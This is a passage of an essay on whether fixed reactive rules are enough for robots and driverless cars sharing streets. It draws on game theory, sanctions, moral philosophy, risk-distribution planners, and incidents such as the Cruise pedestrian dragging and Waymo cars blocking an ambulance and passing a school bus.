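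In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) assume that the people nearest to a collision with their robot will adjust their paths as ORCA would, and the robot plans its own movements jointly with theirs. It covered 6.73 km on a Munich campus, and the operator took over 49 times. More than half of the takeovers happened on pavements beside roads, which Samavi and colleagues attribute to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The robot detected only about three people at a time on average, so the trial wasn't much of a test in crowds.

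A robot that assumes pedestrians will make room may collide with one who doesn't. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) therefore has the robot estimate how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjust how far ahead it plans. Freezing remains a problem. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from places where it is likely to freeze, but it can't prevent freezing entirely without human cooperation. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026) still lists dense crowds as a challenge, partly because many methods consider people in pairs and may miss patterns such as queues and opposing streams.

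Most of these robots deliberate, but they don't reason morally. They predict people's willingness to step aside much as they predict walking speed. But they depend on people stepping aside, and people can refuse. One cafeteria customer noticed that a robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and moved round with it so that he was always in the way.

### Making compliance pay

A strong reply from those who think reactive rules are enough is that someone who would gain by breaking a rule doesn't need a conscience to keep it, as long as the penalty outweighs the gain. Fines, liability for damage and loss of reputation can all serve as penalties.

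At the stadium, a car gains one point by creeping. If the city fines creeping cars F points and catches a proportion p of them, creeping stops paying once pF is greater than 1. When the city catches every car, a fine of 2 turns the table into this:

| | B waits in a car park | B creeps along the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits in a car park** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A creeps along the kerb** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

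Waiting is now better whatever the other car does. The dilemma has gone, and nobody's motives have changed.

Reputation can do the same without a city if the agents are likely to meet again. Suppose each car waits as long as the other does, but creeps at every later meeting once the other cheats. Let δ be the chance, after each meeting, that they meet again. A car that always waits expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total, and one that cheats at the first meeting expects 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Waiting is at least as good whenever δ is one third or more. Two private cars in a crowd of 70,000 will seldom meet twice, but a company with thousands of cars meets the same drivers, pedestrians and regulators every day.

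Sanctions on machines work through the people who control them. A fine won't change how a robot with fixed rules drives, but the company that pays it may rewrite the rules. For this to happen, the law has to let the company be penalized. Electrive reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a fine because it had no human driver. According to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*, new state legislation due to take effect in July 2026 would allow operators to be held liable for their cars' violations.

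Sanctioning pedestrians is harder. Changing Lanes considers having robotaxis film offenders so that cities can fine them automatically, but concludes that no Western city would accept the surveillance. Several American cities and states have also been decriminalising jaywalking. The essay hopes that social disapproval will deter offenders instead, perhaps with the help of a loud alarm that makes bystanders look. It cites smoking in restaurants as a habit that people gave up mainly because others came to find it inconsiderate.

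The philosopher David Gauthier gave this kind of reply a theoretical basis in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He called a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone". People there trade purely for their own benefit, and the outcome can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off, so moral constraints would have nothing to correct. This holds only under certain conditions, including that nobody uses force or fraud and that no bargain has side effects on outsiders.

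Keeping to the right fits this description fairly well, but creeping along the kerb doesn't, because it delays people who have no say in it. In the 70,000-car example, each creeping car saves its owner 300 seconds and delays the others by about 700 seconds in total. A charge equal to the cost of that delay would leave the owner worse off for creeping. In Gauthier's terms, charges and fines can extend the morally free zone.

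Gauthier thought that morality was needed where the market fails. He argued that self-interested people do better there if they become "constrained maximisers", who keep agreements with others likely to keep theirs, even when they could gain by cheating. They do better because other people can partly tell who is trustworthy and leave cheats out of their bargains. He therefore supports the sufficiency claim only where the market works.

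Joel Leibo and colleagues give calculation a smaller role. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that people mostly decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this one. A community's approval and disapproval keep the answers stable. What counts as appropriate differs between an office and a party, and may be partly arbitrary. In a follow-up, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They think AI systems should be designed for lasting disagreement, with norms that suit the context and that communities can adapt.

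If they are right, agents with different values can share a street, provided that they respond to the same sanctions. This would support the claim that reactive rules are enough, but agents would need more than a fixed table of reactions. A robot that moves between communities has to recognise which norms apply where, and somebody has to update the robot when people start to disapprove of something it does.

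### Where sanctions fall short

Sanctions work only if someone notices the violation. To deter a gain of one point, the fine must exceed 10 points if the city catches one creeping car in ten, and 1,000 points if it catches one in a thousand. Courts and voters are unlikely to accept a 1,000-point fine for something so minor. Driverless cars record much of what happens around them, which should make serious violations easier to prove than with human drivers. Small ones, such as passing slightly too close to a cyclist, may still go unreported.

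Some considerate behaviour isn't required by any rule, so an agent can't be punished for leaving it out. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a truck that slows down to let another overtake. This helps the traffic behind, but no regulation requires it. The paper represents a vehicle's moral and social obligations as an extra player in a game, with its own goals but no power to stop the vehicle from disregarding them. Building values into a machine therefore doesn't guarantee compliance either. The paper suggests that designers specify how often a value must take priority, for instance that environmental concerns come before efficiency for more than half of the distance driven.

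The economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof" party, whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause. A firm worth $1 million that risks causing $10 million of damage will take too little care, because it can't lose more than it has. Software agents that exist for a single transaction are an extreme case, because they have no assets and no next meeting, so δ is zero and reputation can't restrain them. The usual remedy is to hold an identifiable owner responsible and require insurance, but this works only if others can trace the agent to its owner.

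Very powerful agents pose the opposite problem. A large company can treat fines as a running cost, and a city that depends on its service may hesitate to suspend it. Strength also matters during an encounter. In Soni and Fox's model, when one side is stronger, it yields less and wins more often, while the weaker side yields as much as it would against an equal. Human drivers have long had this advantage at crossings because their cars are dangerous. An autonomous vehicle that keeps some chance of not yielding, so that people can't exploit it, regains part of that advantage. Soni and Fox suggest that the vehicle could briefly intrude into pedestrians' personal space instead of threatening them with a real collision. This would be much less dangerous, though still unpleasant for the pedestrian.

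Even sanctions that work perfectly can support a bad rule. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, that almost any norm can last if people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. A hospital could have a convention that patients on crutches let delivery robots go first. The patients would comply because they would be hurt more in a collision, and nobody would get hit. Premise 3 would hold, since everyone follows the rule, but that is no reason to think the rule is fair.

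### Cooperation as a duty of the machine

Seng Loke, a computer scientist, thinks that machines in public places should do more for one another than follow the rules. *Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) argues that robots and vehicles with different owners should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if cooperating causes problems. In his view, a machine that shares public space and doesn't cooperate is "not behaving ethically". His examples include delivery robots that form a single file on a narrow pavement to leave room for pedestrians, even if this makes their own trips longer, and robots that help one another after a breakdown.

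He takes the idea from Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle. Each machine would choose the action that works out best if all of them take it, instead of the action that is best for itself given what the others do. This gives the right answer at the stadium: if all the cars do the same thing, waiting earns each car 3 and creeping earns it 1, so each waits.

Two identical robots that meet at a doorway and ask the question about going or waiting will both wait forever. They have to ask instead which *rule* they would want everyone to follow, such as "whoever arrives first goes first", so they again rely on a convention.

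Loke illustrates the value of cooperation with the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Both do best with the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Neither hunter gains by abandoning the stag if the other keeps to the plan, so they mainly need confidence in each other. Cooperation is much easier here than in the stadium, where an agent gains by cheating even when everyone else is reliable. Loke accepts that others could take advantage of a machine inclined to cooperate, and that cooperating can be ethical but leave the cooperator worse off.

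His practical proposals also require less of the machines than his principle does. A city could offer "cooperation rules" for robots to download and certify robots that behave cooperatively. A delivery robot and a cleaning robot would then make way for each other, perhaps in a pre-programmed way. The ethical requirement falls on the designers and the city, and a reactive robot could comply.

A simple rule can give some protection against exploitation. *Tit for tat*, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates at the first meeting and then copies whatever the other player did last time. It needs a little memory and a way to recognise the other player, but no moral reasoning. Robots could use it for favours such as sharing parking spaces or traffic information, but not for braking, because a car has to stop for someone even if that person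 cut in front of it the day before.

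## Harm without a collision

Even when every vehicle on a street follows the rules, none hits anything, and conventions settle who goes first, a car can still keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. It can also pass cyclists so closely that, over many trips, it exposes them to far more danger than its own passengers. These harms count against premise 4, according to which those conditions are enough for safety.

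Premise 4 would hold under the narrow definition of safety, but the claim that reactive rules are enough would then cover much less than most people want from machines on public streets. A vehicle can cause harm by where it stops or how it moves after a crash, even if it has no duty to rescue people. Researchers have tested such a duty on robots.

### What a car does when it can't go on

A driverless car that meets something it can't handle falls back on a minimal risk condition, a stopped or otherwise stable state. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) explain that the car usually slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. They identify the underlying assumption that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to cause an accident.

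The assumption is sensible for a mechanical fault or a blinded sensor, since a stationary car can't run into anyone. But it depends on everyone else being able to get round the car, and it doesn't account for the danger of driving to a better stopping place. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name implies more than the standard requires. The standard requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest level available.

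Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, turned the idea into a table with five levels of malfunction. An investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published reproduces the table. At level 1, the car works normally until the end of its shift. At level 2, it finishes its trip under stricter limits, and at level 3, it pulls over at the side of the road. At level 4, it slows gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. At level 5, when the main driving system has failed completely, it stops quickly in its lane.

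Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a separate set of responses after a collision. These responses are reactive rules in the strict sense. The car either pulled over out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on what it had hit, which side of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

On 2 October 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

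The Cruise car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again one twentieth of a second later with her underneath. It dragged her for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to the collision rules. The software inferred which side of the car was involved in the impact from where it had last placed nearby objects. The car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only one raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a manoeuvre to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled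 the edge of the lane, so it drove on to look for a place to stop.

A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them, but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

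Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some sort of impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Cruise paid for the analysis, so this criticism is more credible than the findings in the car's favor, such as the finding that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian either.

The first part of the event was plainly a collision, and a defender of premise 4 could call the whole event one long collision. But once the car had stopped, there was no further collision for a rule to prevent, because the road ahead was clear and the person in danger was already under the car. The further harm came from a manoeuvre that the designers had added for safety.

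The car's assessment of danger had also been narrow before the impact. Nearly five seconds earlier, it had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. Its planner checked only whether either path would cross the car's own, not whether the two might hit each other, and the car kept accelerating. Exponent counts this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. A human driver who saw a possible collision in the next lane might have slowed down, even with her own lane empty.

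Tandon and colleagues blame the harm in this case on a sudden stop, but Exponent's reconstruction shows that the car did the additional damage when it pulled over. The car would have done less harm by staying still, so the crash doesn't count against the assumption that less motion means less risk.

### The ambulance in Austin

The assumption failed in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. After a shooting on West Sixth Street killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance heading to the scene. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies* describes a bystander's video in which the car stands in the road, then inches forward without clearing the way. A police officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then gets in and drives it away. Waymo says the car had immediately begun a U-turn to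 make room.

Robert Luckritz, who heads the local emergency medical service, said his crews were on scene within 57 seconds. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he said. But he was in touch with Waymo about his concerns.

There is no good reason to doubt him, so the case is not evidence that the car hurt anyone, but it does show that a car can create danger without touching anything. A patient who is bleeding heavily may not have a minute to spare, and the outcome depends on whether another crew has already arrived, which the car doesn't control.

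The case is weaker evidence that the car needed moral reasoning. Drivers already have a rule to make way for ambulances. If Waymo's account is right, the car was trying to follow that rule but was too slow or clumsy in a confined space.

### How common such incidents are

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 entries of this kind from news reports, a legislative hearing and official filings. They sorted the entries by the part of the driving system that fell short, and gave most of them two labels.

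| Part of the system | What it does | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognises what is around the vehicle | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | Chooses where to go | 6 | Cars stopped for bad weather in places that partly blocked traffic |
| Control | Carries out the movement | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped at once in a neighbourhood of narrow streets |

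Seven of the 11 entries describe machines that stopped in someone's way. The collection can't show how often this happens, or what share of all failures it makes up, because it includes only reported cases. Nobody counted the trips on which nothing went wrong, and people are more likely to report a robotaxi in front of a fire engine than one that pauses on an empty street. The entries also differ in kind, since one concerns a delivery robot and another covers repeated stops in front of buses and trams. Tandon and colleagues call the collection a small sample and complain that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

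The labels are also debatable. Tandon and colleagues classify the Cruise dragging incident under perception and control, but the decision to pull over looks like a planning failure too.

Their proposed remedies are mostly about understanding people. Cars should recognise who has authority at a scene, follow gestures and spoken instructions, and get help from remote staff more easily. One system they cite recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. That is impressive, but it still misread about one gesture in 33, even under controlled conditions. To obey a police officer's wave, a car has to recognise the officer and the wave, but it doesn't have to work out why the ambulance matters.

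### Who bears the risk when nothing happens

Even when an autonomous car hits nobody and blocks nobody, its choice of position affects how much danger each person is in. For example, if it has to pass between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left, it can drive closer to the cyclist or closer to the lorry.

Suppose also that in position A the car would hit the cyclist three times in a million passes and the lorry once. In position B it would hit the cyclist once and the lorry ten times. On a scale where a death counts as 1, a collision with the cyclist does her 0.8 units of harm on average, and a collision with the lorry does the car's passenger 0.2 units. These numbers are invented and exclude harm to the lorry driver, who is fairly safe. Multiplying the number of collisions by the harm in each gives the expected harm per million passes.

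| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position A** | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| **Position B** | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A planner that minimises total harm picks A. One that protects whoever is worst off picks B, where that person's expected harm is 2.0 rather than 2.4. A planner that minimises collisions also picks A, by four to 11, which puts most of the expected harm on the cyclist even though nobody decided that it should.

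There are decent arguments for both positions. Position A does less harm overall, and people who cycle on some days and take taxis on others might prefer it for that reason. The argument for B is that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, whereas the cyclist gains nothing from being overtaken and has no car body to protect her. A company that sells rides has a commercial reason to prefer A, since the passenger is its customer.

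On almost every pass, the car touches nothing in either position. A rule that penalizes only collisions would therefore give both positions a perfect score nearly every time. But over ten million passes, a fleet would hit about 30 cyclists with its cars in position A and about ten with them in position B.

A defender can point out that the car can also stay behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. This is often the right answer, and it removes many supposed dilemmas with only a short delay, but not all of them. On a road with a steady stream of lorries, the car could be stuck for miles, and impatient drivers behind it might overtake dangerously.

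### Planners that make the choice explicit

Some researchers have built planners that explicitly calculate how to share danger, treating it as a choice. They draw on the *ethics of risk*, the study of how to distribute chances of harm fairly, rather than on the question of whom a car should hit when a crash is certain.

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published one such planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). For each path the car might take, it estimates the risk to each road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It favors paths that keep the total risk low, the risk to the worst-off person low, and differences in risk between people small. It also accounts for who is responsible for the danger and sets a maximum acceptable risk.

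In the cyclist example, the total favours A by 0.2. The worst-off principle favours B by 0.4, and equality favours B by 1.0, because the gap between the two people is 2.2 in A and 1.2 in B. With equal weights, B wins easily. If equality has no weight, A wins only if the total gets more than twice as much weight as the worst-off principle. Because these weights are explicit, engineers, regulators and the public can debate them, which is harder with a planner that has learned its lane position from recordings of human drivers.

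Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) use a different method to reach something similar in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a *claim* on the car's behaviour, and the worse the person would be hurt, the stronger the claim. A *valence* is an extra weight on that claim that reflects what the public finds acceptable, such as giving priority to children. A *profile* is the rule that settles conflicts between claims. One example profile favours the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the passenger isn't severe.

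In ordinary driving, their planner penalises the car for getting close to each road user and multiplies the penalty by that person's weight. A heavier weight for the cyclist therefore moves the car towards the lorry or slows it down. Applying the same weighting to the table shows that a small change in weight can change which option is better. If the cyclist's harm counts w times as much as the passenger's, A scores 2.4w + 0.2 and B scores 0.8w + 2.0, so B becomes better, and the car moves across the lane, once w exceeds 1.125.

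If every available action leads to a collision, the planner chooses by expected harm. It multiplies a person's change in velocity in the crash by a constant for how vulnerable that kind of road user is and by the probability of the outcome. One version minimises the largest expected harm to anyone, provided that the harm to the others stays below a danger threshold. It must also follow the traffic code and may not endanger uninvolved people, so it can't swerve onto the pavement.

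Evans and colleagues write that in ordinary conditions a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, which sounds like premise 4. Yet they say that limits on the risk to others are needed in all situations, and their formula applies the weights in ordinary driving too. The cyclist example suggests that applying them there is right, because safety comes in degrees and giving one person more of it can leave another with less.

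They deny that their car reasons morally, because it doesn't understand what the numbers mean. But it does deliberate morally in the sense used here, because it compares outcomes and counts harm to others as a reason against them. The disagreement is mostly about words, since both descriptions fit a machine that weighs people's safety while it drives, using weights that people chose beforehand.

### Whether another rule would do

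A defender of reactive rules would naturally reply that each of these failures calls for another rule, not a machine that thinks about ethics. That reply works quite well for these cases.

After the crash, Cruise updated its collision software and said the car would have remained stationary with the new version. The original rules already contained the right response, but the car had faulty information about the side of the impact and chose the wrong one. A safer rule would depend on less information. For example, a car that has hit anything other than a vehicle could stay put until a person has checked. Koopman favours a brief wait for remote help, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for confirmation could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already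 pulling over.

Moral deliberation might have helped the car only if it had allowed for the chance that someone was in its way. Suppose dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. The car should then wait a minute whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000, which it nearly always does after an unexplained impact. But engineers can do this calculation once and write the result as a rule.

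In Austin, the further rule would be to clear a path for an ambulance by any safe route and obey anyone directing traffic. This is in tension with the rule for Cruise, which is to stay put. Koopman suspects that Cruise automated the quick pull-over partly because of criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, a rule meant to prevent obstruction contributed to the dragging.

Ranking the two rules would settle this conflict, as a ranking did in aviation. A car that may have hit a person would stay where it is, even if it blocks an ambulance, until someone at the scene says otherwise. That would have worked in San Francisco, where emergency crews asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car in place until the woman had been freed. The ranking would need an exception for cases such as a car stopped on a railway crossing. A rule to wait for remote help also works only if someone is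 free to answer, and during the San Francisco power failure cars sometimes waited a long time.

A fixed passing distance may be enough in the cyclist's case. Several European countries require drivers to leave 1.5 m, and a car can follow that rule without estimating anyone's expected harm. Legislators still had to decide how to share the risk when they set the distance, but the car only has to measure the gap.

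So further rules can deal with all three cases, at least after the event, but the rule for Cruise came after the injury. Cruise estimated that its software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To have a 95% chance of seeing such an event in testing, a company would have to drive about three times that far, or 30 million to 300 million miles. Cruise had driven just over five million.

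The repair also depends on people finding out what happened. NHTSA records that Cruise's first two written reports on the crash left out the dragging, which the company first described in a report a month later. The new rule was also never tested much. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025), so the main evidence that the update would have worked is the company's own claim.

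However, an event can be too rare to show up in testing and still be easy to imagine. For example, Koopman argues that after a collision a car shouldn't move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

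## Whether designers can do the moral thinking in advance

A designer who imagines a pedestrian trapped under a car can write a rule for that case before it happens. Premise 5 says the same of moral questions in general, that people answer them at design time and the machine only carries out the answers. This is the most defensible part of the claim that reactive rules are enough, because anyone who holds it accepts that sharing a street raises moral questions.

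Designers might decide in advance what a machine should do in a given situation, such as stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and the machine can follow that rule reactively. Or they might set only a standard, such as how much a cyclist's injury counts compared with a passenger's, and leave the machine to predict outcomes and apply the standard on the road. People supply the ethics in both cases, but a machine that applies such a standard to several predicted outcomes is deliberating morally in the sense used here. Reactive rules are therefore enough only if designers can decide in advance what the machine should do.

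### Ethics as the designer's job

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon (2019) argues that ethical theories are for a machine's designers to use. He counts an agent as ethical if it behaves in a way we would consider ethical in a person, whatever goes on inside it. He thinks engineers can build such agents now, while agents that do their own ethical reasoning may be a long way off.

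He gives an example based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each of two agents chooses to work or to play. Work produces more food than one agent needs, and play produces none. In winter, an agent that played must ask the other for food, and dies if it gets none. If both played, both die. A designer who maps all the states and the moves between them can foresee this and delete "play" from the summer options. Neither agent will then starve, and neither has to know why the option is missing. Electronic institutions, which are online marketplaces for software agents, work this way, offering each agent only legal moves. A well-known early one copied Barcelona's fish market.

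Bench-Capon points out that reactive agents may behave just like agents that work out the consequences for themselves, because the designer has done the reasoning beforehand. This is hard to fault in a small, closed system.

Removing an option also removes its good uses. One worker produces enough for two, so the agents could agree to take turns working and playing, but not if the designer has removed the option to play. To allow this, the designer has to add the agreement to the model, and each further exception makes the model bigger. Bench-Capon concludes that hard-wired rules suit only simple, well-defined systems, and that a truly ethical agent must be able to consider breaking a norm.

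Suppose the grasshopper turns up with a gun. The designer's model contains no guns, so the ant refuses to share, as its rules require, and the grasshopper shoots it. An ant that calculated consequences from the same model wouldn't have predicted the shot either. Surprises therefore count against premise 5 only where a deliberating agent could notice what its designer left out. Bench-Capon proposes an agent that weighs arguments for and against each action and accepts new arguments from others, including the grasshopper's threat. Others can lie to such an agent, so it also needs a separate way to decide what to believe.

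### The dispute over artificial moral agents

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that anyone should build machines that reason morally. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about right and wrong, not only about safety, without human input at the time. They examine researchers' reasons for building such robots and find none convincing.

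The most relevant reason here for giving robots moral reasoning is that they might otherwise hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. A lift door has a sensor, a lawnmower has a guard, and people don't normally use chainsaws in nurseries. Nor does a robot need moral reasoning just because it works somewhere morally important. A therapy dog works with vulnerable patients, and its trainers make it safe and reliable without expecting it to think about ethics.

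Some researchers reply that software has become too complex for engineers to foresee what it will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins again suggest limiting the context in which it operates. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its next move, but a surprising move couldn't hurt anyone because the program only plays Go. Limiting the context works less well for cars. A company can keep its cars out of snow or off motorways, but people on the streets can still behave in ways its engineers didn't foresee.

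Formosa and Ryan reply to them directly in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough when asking a person would be too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A machine may let harm happen by doing nothing, for example when somebody has fallen into a river. It may have to choose between people, as a triage robot would if there were too little medicine. Or safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse a drug.

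These cases show that machines will face moral questions, but not that a machine has to answer them at run time. Formosa and Ryan's example of a simple moral machine is a car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest. They say engineers could probably build one today, but leave open whether they should. An engineer could store the same behaviour in a table, where the entry for three people ahead and one to the left is to go left. In either case, someone decided before the car left the factory that the number of pedestrians should determine where it swerves.

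The patient's case is similar. Susan and Michael Anderson gave a program examples of correct decisions about whether a health worker should challenge a patient who refuses treatment. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) reports the principle the program extracted, which is that the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient isn't deciding fully freely and accepting it would either do any harm or give up a large benefit. The principle is short enough to hard-code, but the difficulty at run time is finding out whether a particular patient is deciding freely.

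So Formosa and Ryan have a good case against the view that machines need no moral content, but a defender of premise 5 doesn't hold that view. Well-meant rules that turn out to be wrong are a bigger problem for the premise.

### Clear answers that are wrong

When two rules conflict, or no rule applies, a program can detect the problem and do something cautious. Rule 2 of the regulations for ships exists partly for such cases. But when a rule gives one clear answer and that answer is wrong, the program has no such problem to detect. Bench-Capon mentions a motorist who doesn't swerve to avoid a pedestrian because he would have to drive on the wrong side of the road. Few people would excuse him because he was obeying the law.

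Another example comes from Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who use it to warn against machines that overrule people. A couple have been drinking at home, an argument turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, which has a breathalyser and won't start. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't think the right response is obvious, since she might crash and hurt somebody else. The breathalyser does no moral reasoning. Its designers did the moral thinking in advance, with ordinary drunk drivers in mind, and their rule also applies to a woman fleeing violence.

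In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021), Nick Reed and colleagues ask when a car in ordinary traffic should speed or mount the pavement to keep people safe. They argue that the present traffic rules don't suit automated vehicles, but that writing new rules just for them would be a mistake. Instead, they propose that governments, with help from citizens, define "ethical goal functions", which are formulas for scoring outcomes. The car would use the formula to choose its action, even if the action broke a rule. In *Brake or Drive* (2023), Astrid Rakow and Maike Schwammberger likewise treat traffic rules and morality as separate things an automated vehicle has to reconcile.

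A defender of reactive rules would rather write the exceptions down. Britain's Highway Code does this for the solid white line in the middle of a road. If the road is clear, a driver may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. A car can measure most of these conditions. The rule gives the wrong answer when a cyclist is doing 11 mph on an empty road, because the car has to stay behind, but this causes only a short delay. Designers mainly need to find the cases where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

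Designers can work out some exceptions to the rules in advance. Suppose a car could let an ambulance through 30 seconds sooner by creeping onto a pavement that looks empty. Suppose also that one ambulance in 100 is on its way to a cardiac arrest, and that a 30-second delay lowers such a patient's chance of survival by four percentage points. Moving then saves 0.0004 lives on average. If the move kills somebody once in ten million times, it saves 4,000 times as many lives as it takes. (I invented these numbers, but the margin is wide enough that even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion.) The designers can write the exception, and the car never needs to repeat the calculation. The result could change if a parked van hides half the pavement, so the designers also have to think of that case and add a condition for it.

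Exceptions also make drivers less predictable, and predictability is part of the purpose of rules. Bench-Capon notes that a prudent driver already allows for oncoming vehicles that are on the wrong side of the road for a good reason. Other drivers would have to allow for much more from a car that breaks rules whenever its own scoring favours doing so than from one with a short, published list of exceptions.

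How people judge exceptions to rules gives some support to both sides. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues, examines the rule against cutting in line. Participants accepted some reasons for going ahead of others in places such as a deli and an airport, and rejected others, so a machine that always enforced the rule would often disagree with them. But the paper also proposes a formal model of these judgements that a program could use, which suggests that people's exceptions may be regular enough to prepare in advance. Such a model is most reliable for the kinds of case that researchers thought to ask about. Jumping a queue is also a much smaller matter than mounting a pavement, and people can accept something that is wrong.

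### Letting the passenger overrule the car

Another option is to let somebody on the spot overrule the machine. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask when a machine should refuse an order and when its user should be able to insist. They mostly discuss users' commands, but one of their examples also involves a traffic rule. A passenger orders a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. In a second version, the taxi also refuses a passenger who has no emergency and argues only that the street is empty and nobody is watching.

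Their proposal depends on why the machine refuses:

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The machine can't do the task | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to others nearby | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

A user who insists despite the machine's objection must accept liability. If the objection is moral or legal, the user must also argue the point with the machine first.

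Designers could fix this whole table in advance, and it would sensibly let the passenger decide whether the emergency justifies breaking the law, because only the passenger knows about the emergency. But the car still has to determine whether the illegal U-turn would also endanger others, because the passenger may overrule the car only if the turn is safe for them. The passenger also gets all the benefit of arriving sooner, while other people bear part of the risk.

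This table would not help the woman whose car won't start, since a drunk driver endangers others. Refusing her may be right, but the designers would have decided without hearing her reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested the scheme, so it is hard to say how often people would misuse an override.

### Asking somebody at a distance

A company could instead send hard cases to its own staff, who aren't rushing to hospital. Formosa and Ryan rightly object that there is no time for this when a car has to brake in an emergency, but that is also where reactive rules work best. Referral is meant for a car that has already stopped and can't determine whether to go on. In San Francisco, referral failed because too many cars requested help at once. In Austin, on 12 January 2026, a car requested help and received the wrong answer.

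Land Line summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. At 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stood with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop, and there were no crashes.

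This was an error of fact, not of moral reasoning. Legislators had settled the moral question long before, and the car had the right rule and had begun to obey it. The assistant presumably knew why people stop for school buses. A car that could reason about right and wrong would have received the same false information and might well have driven on too.

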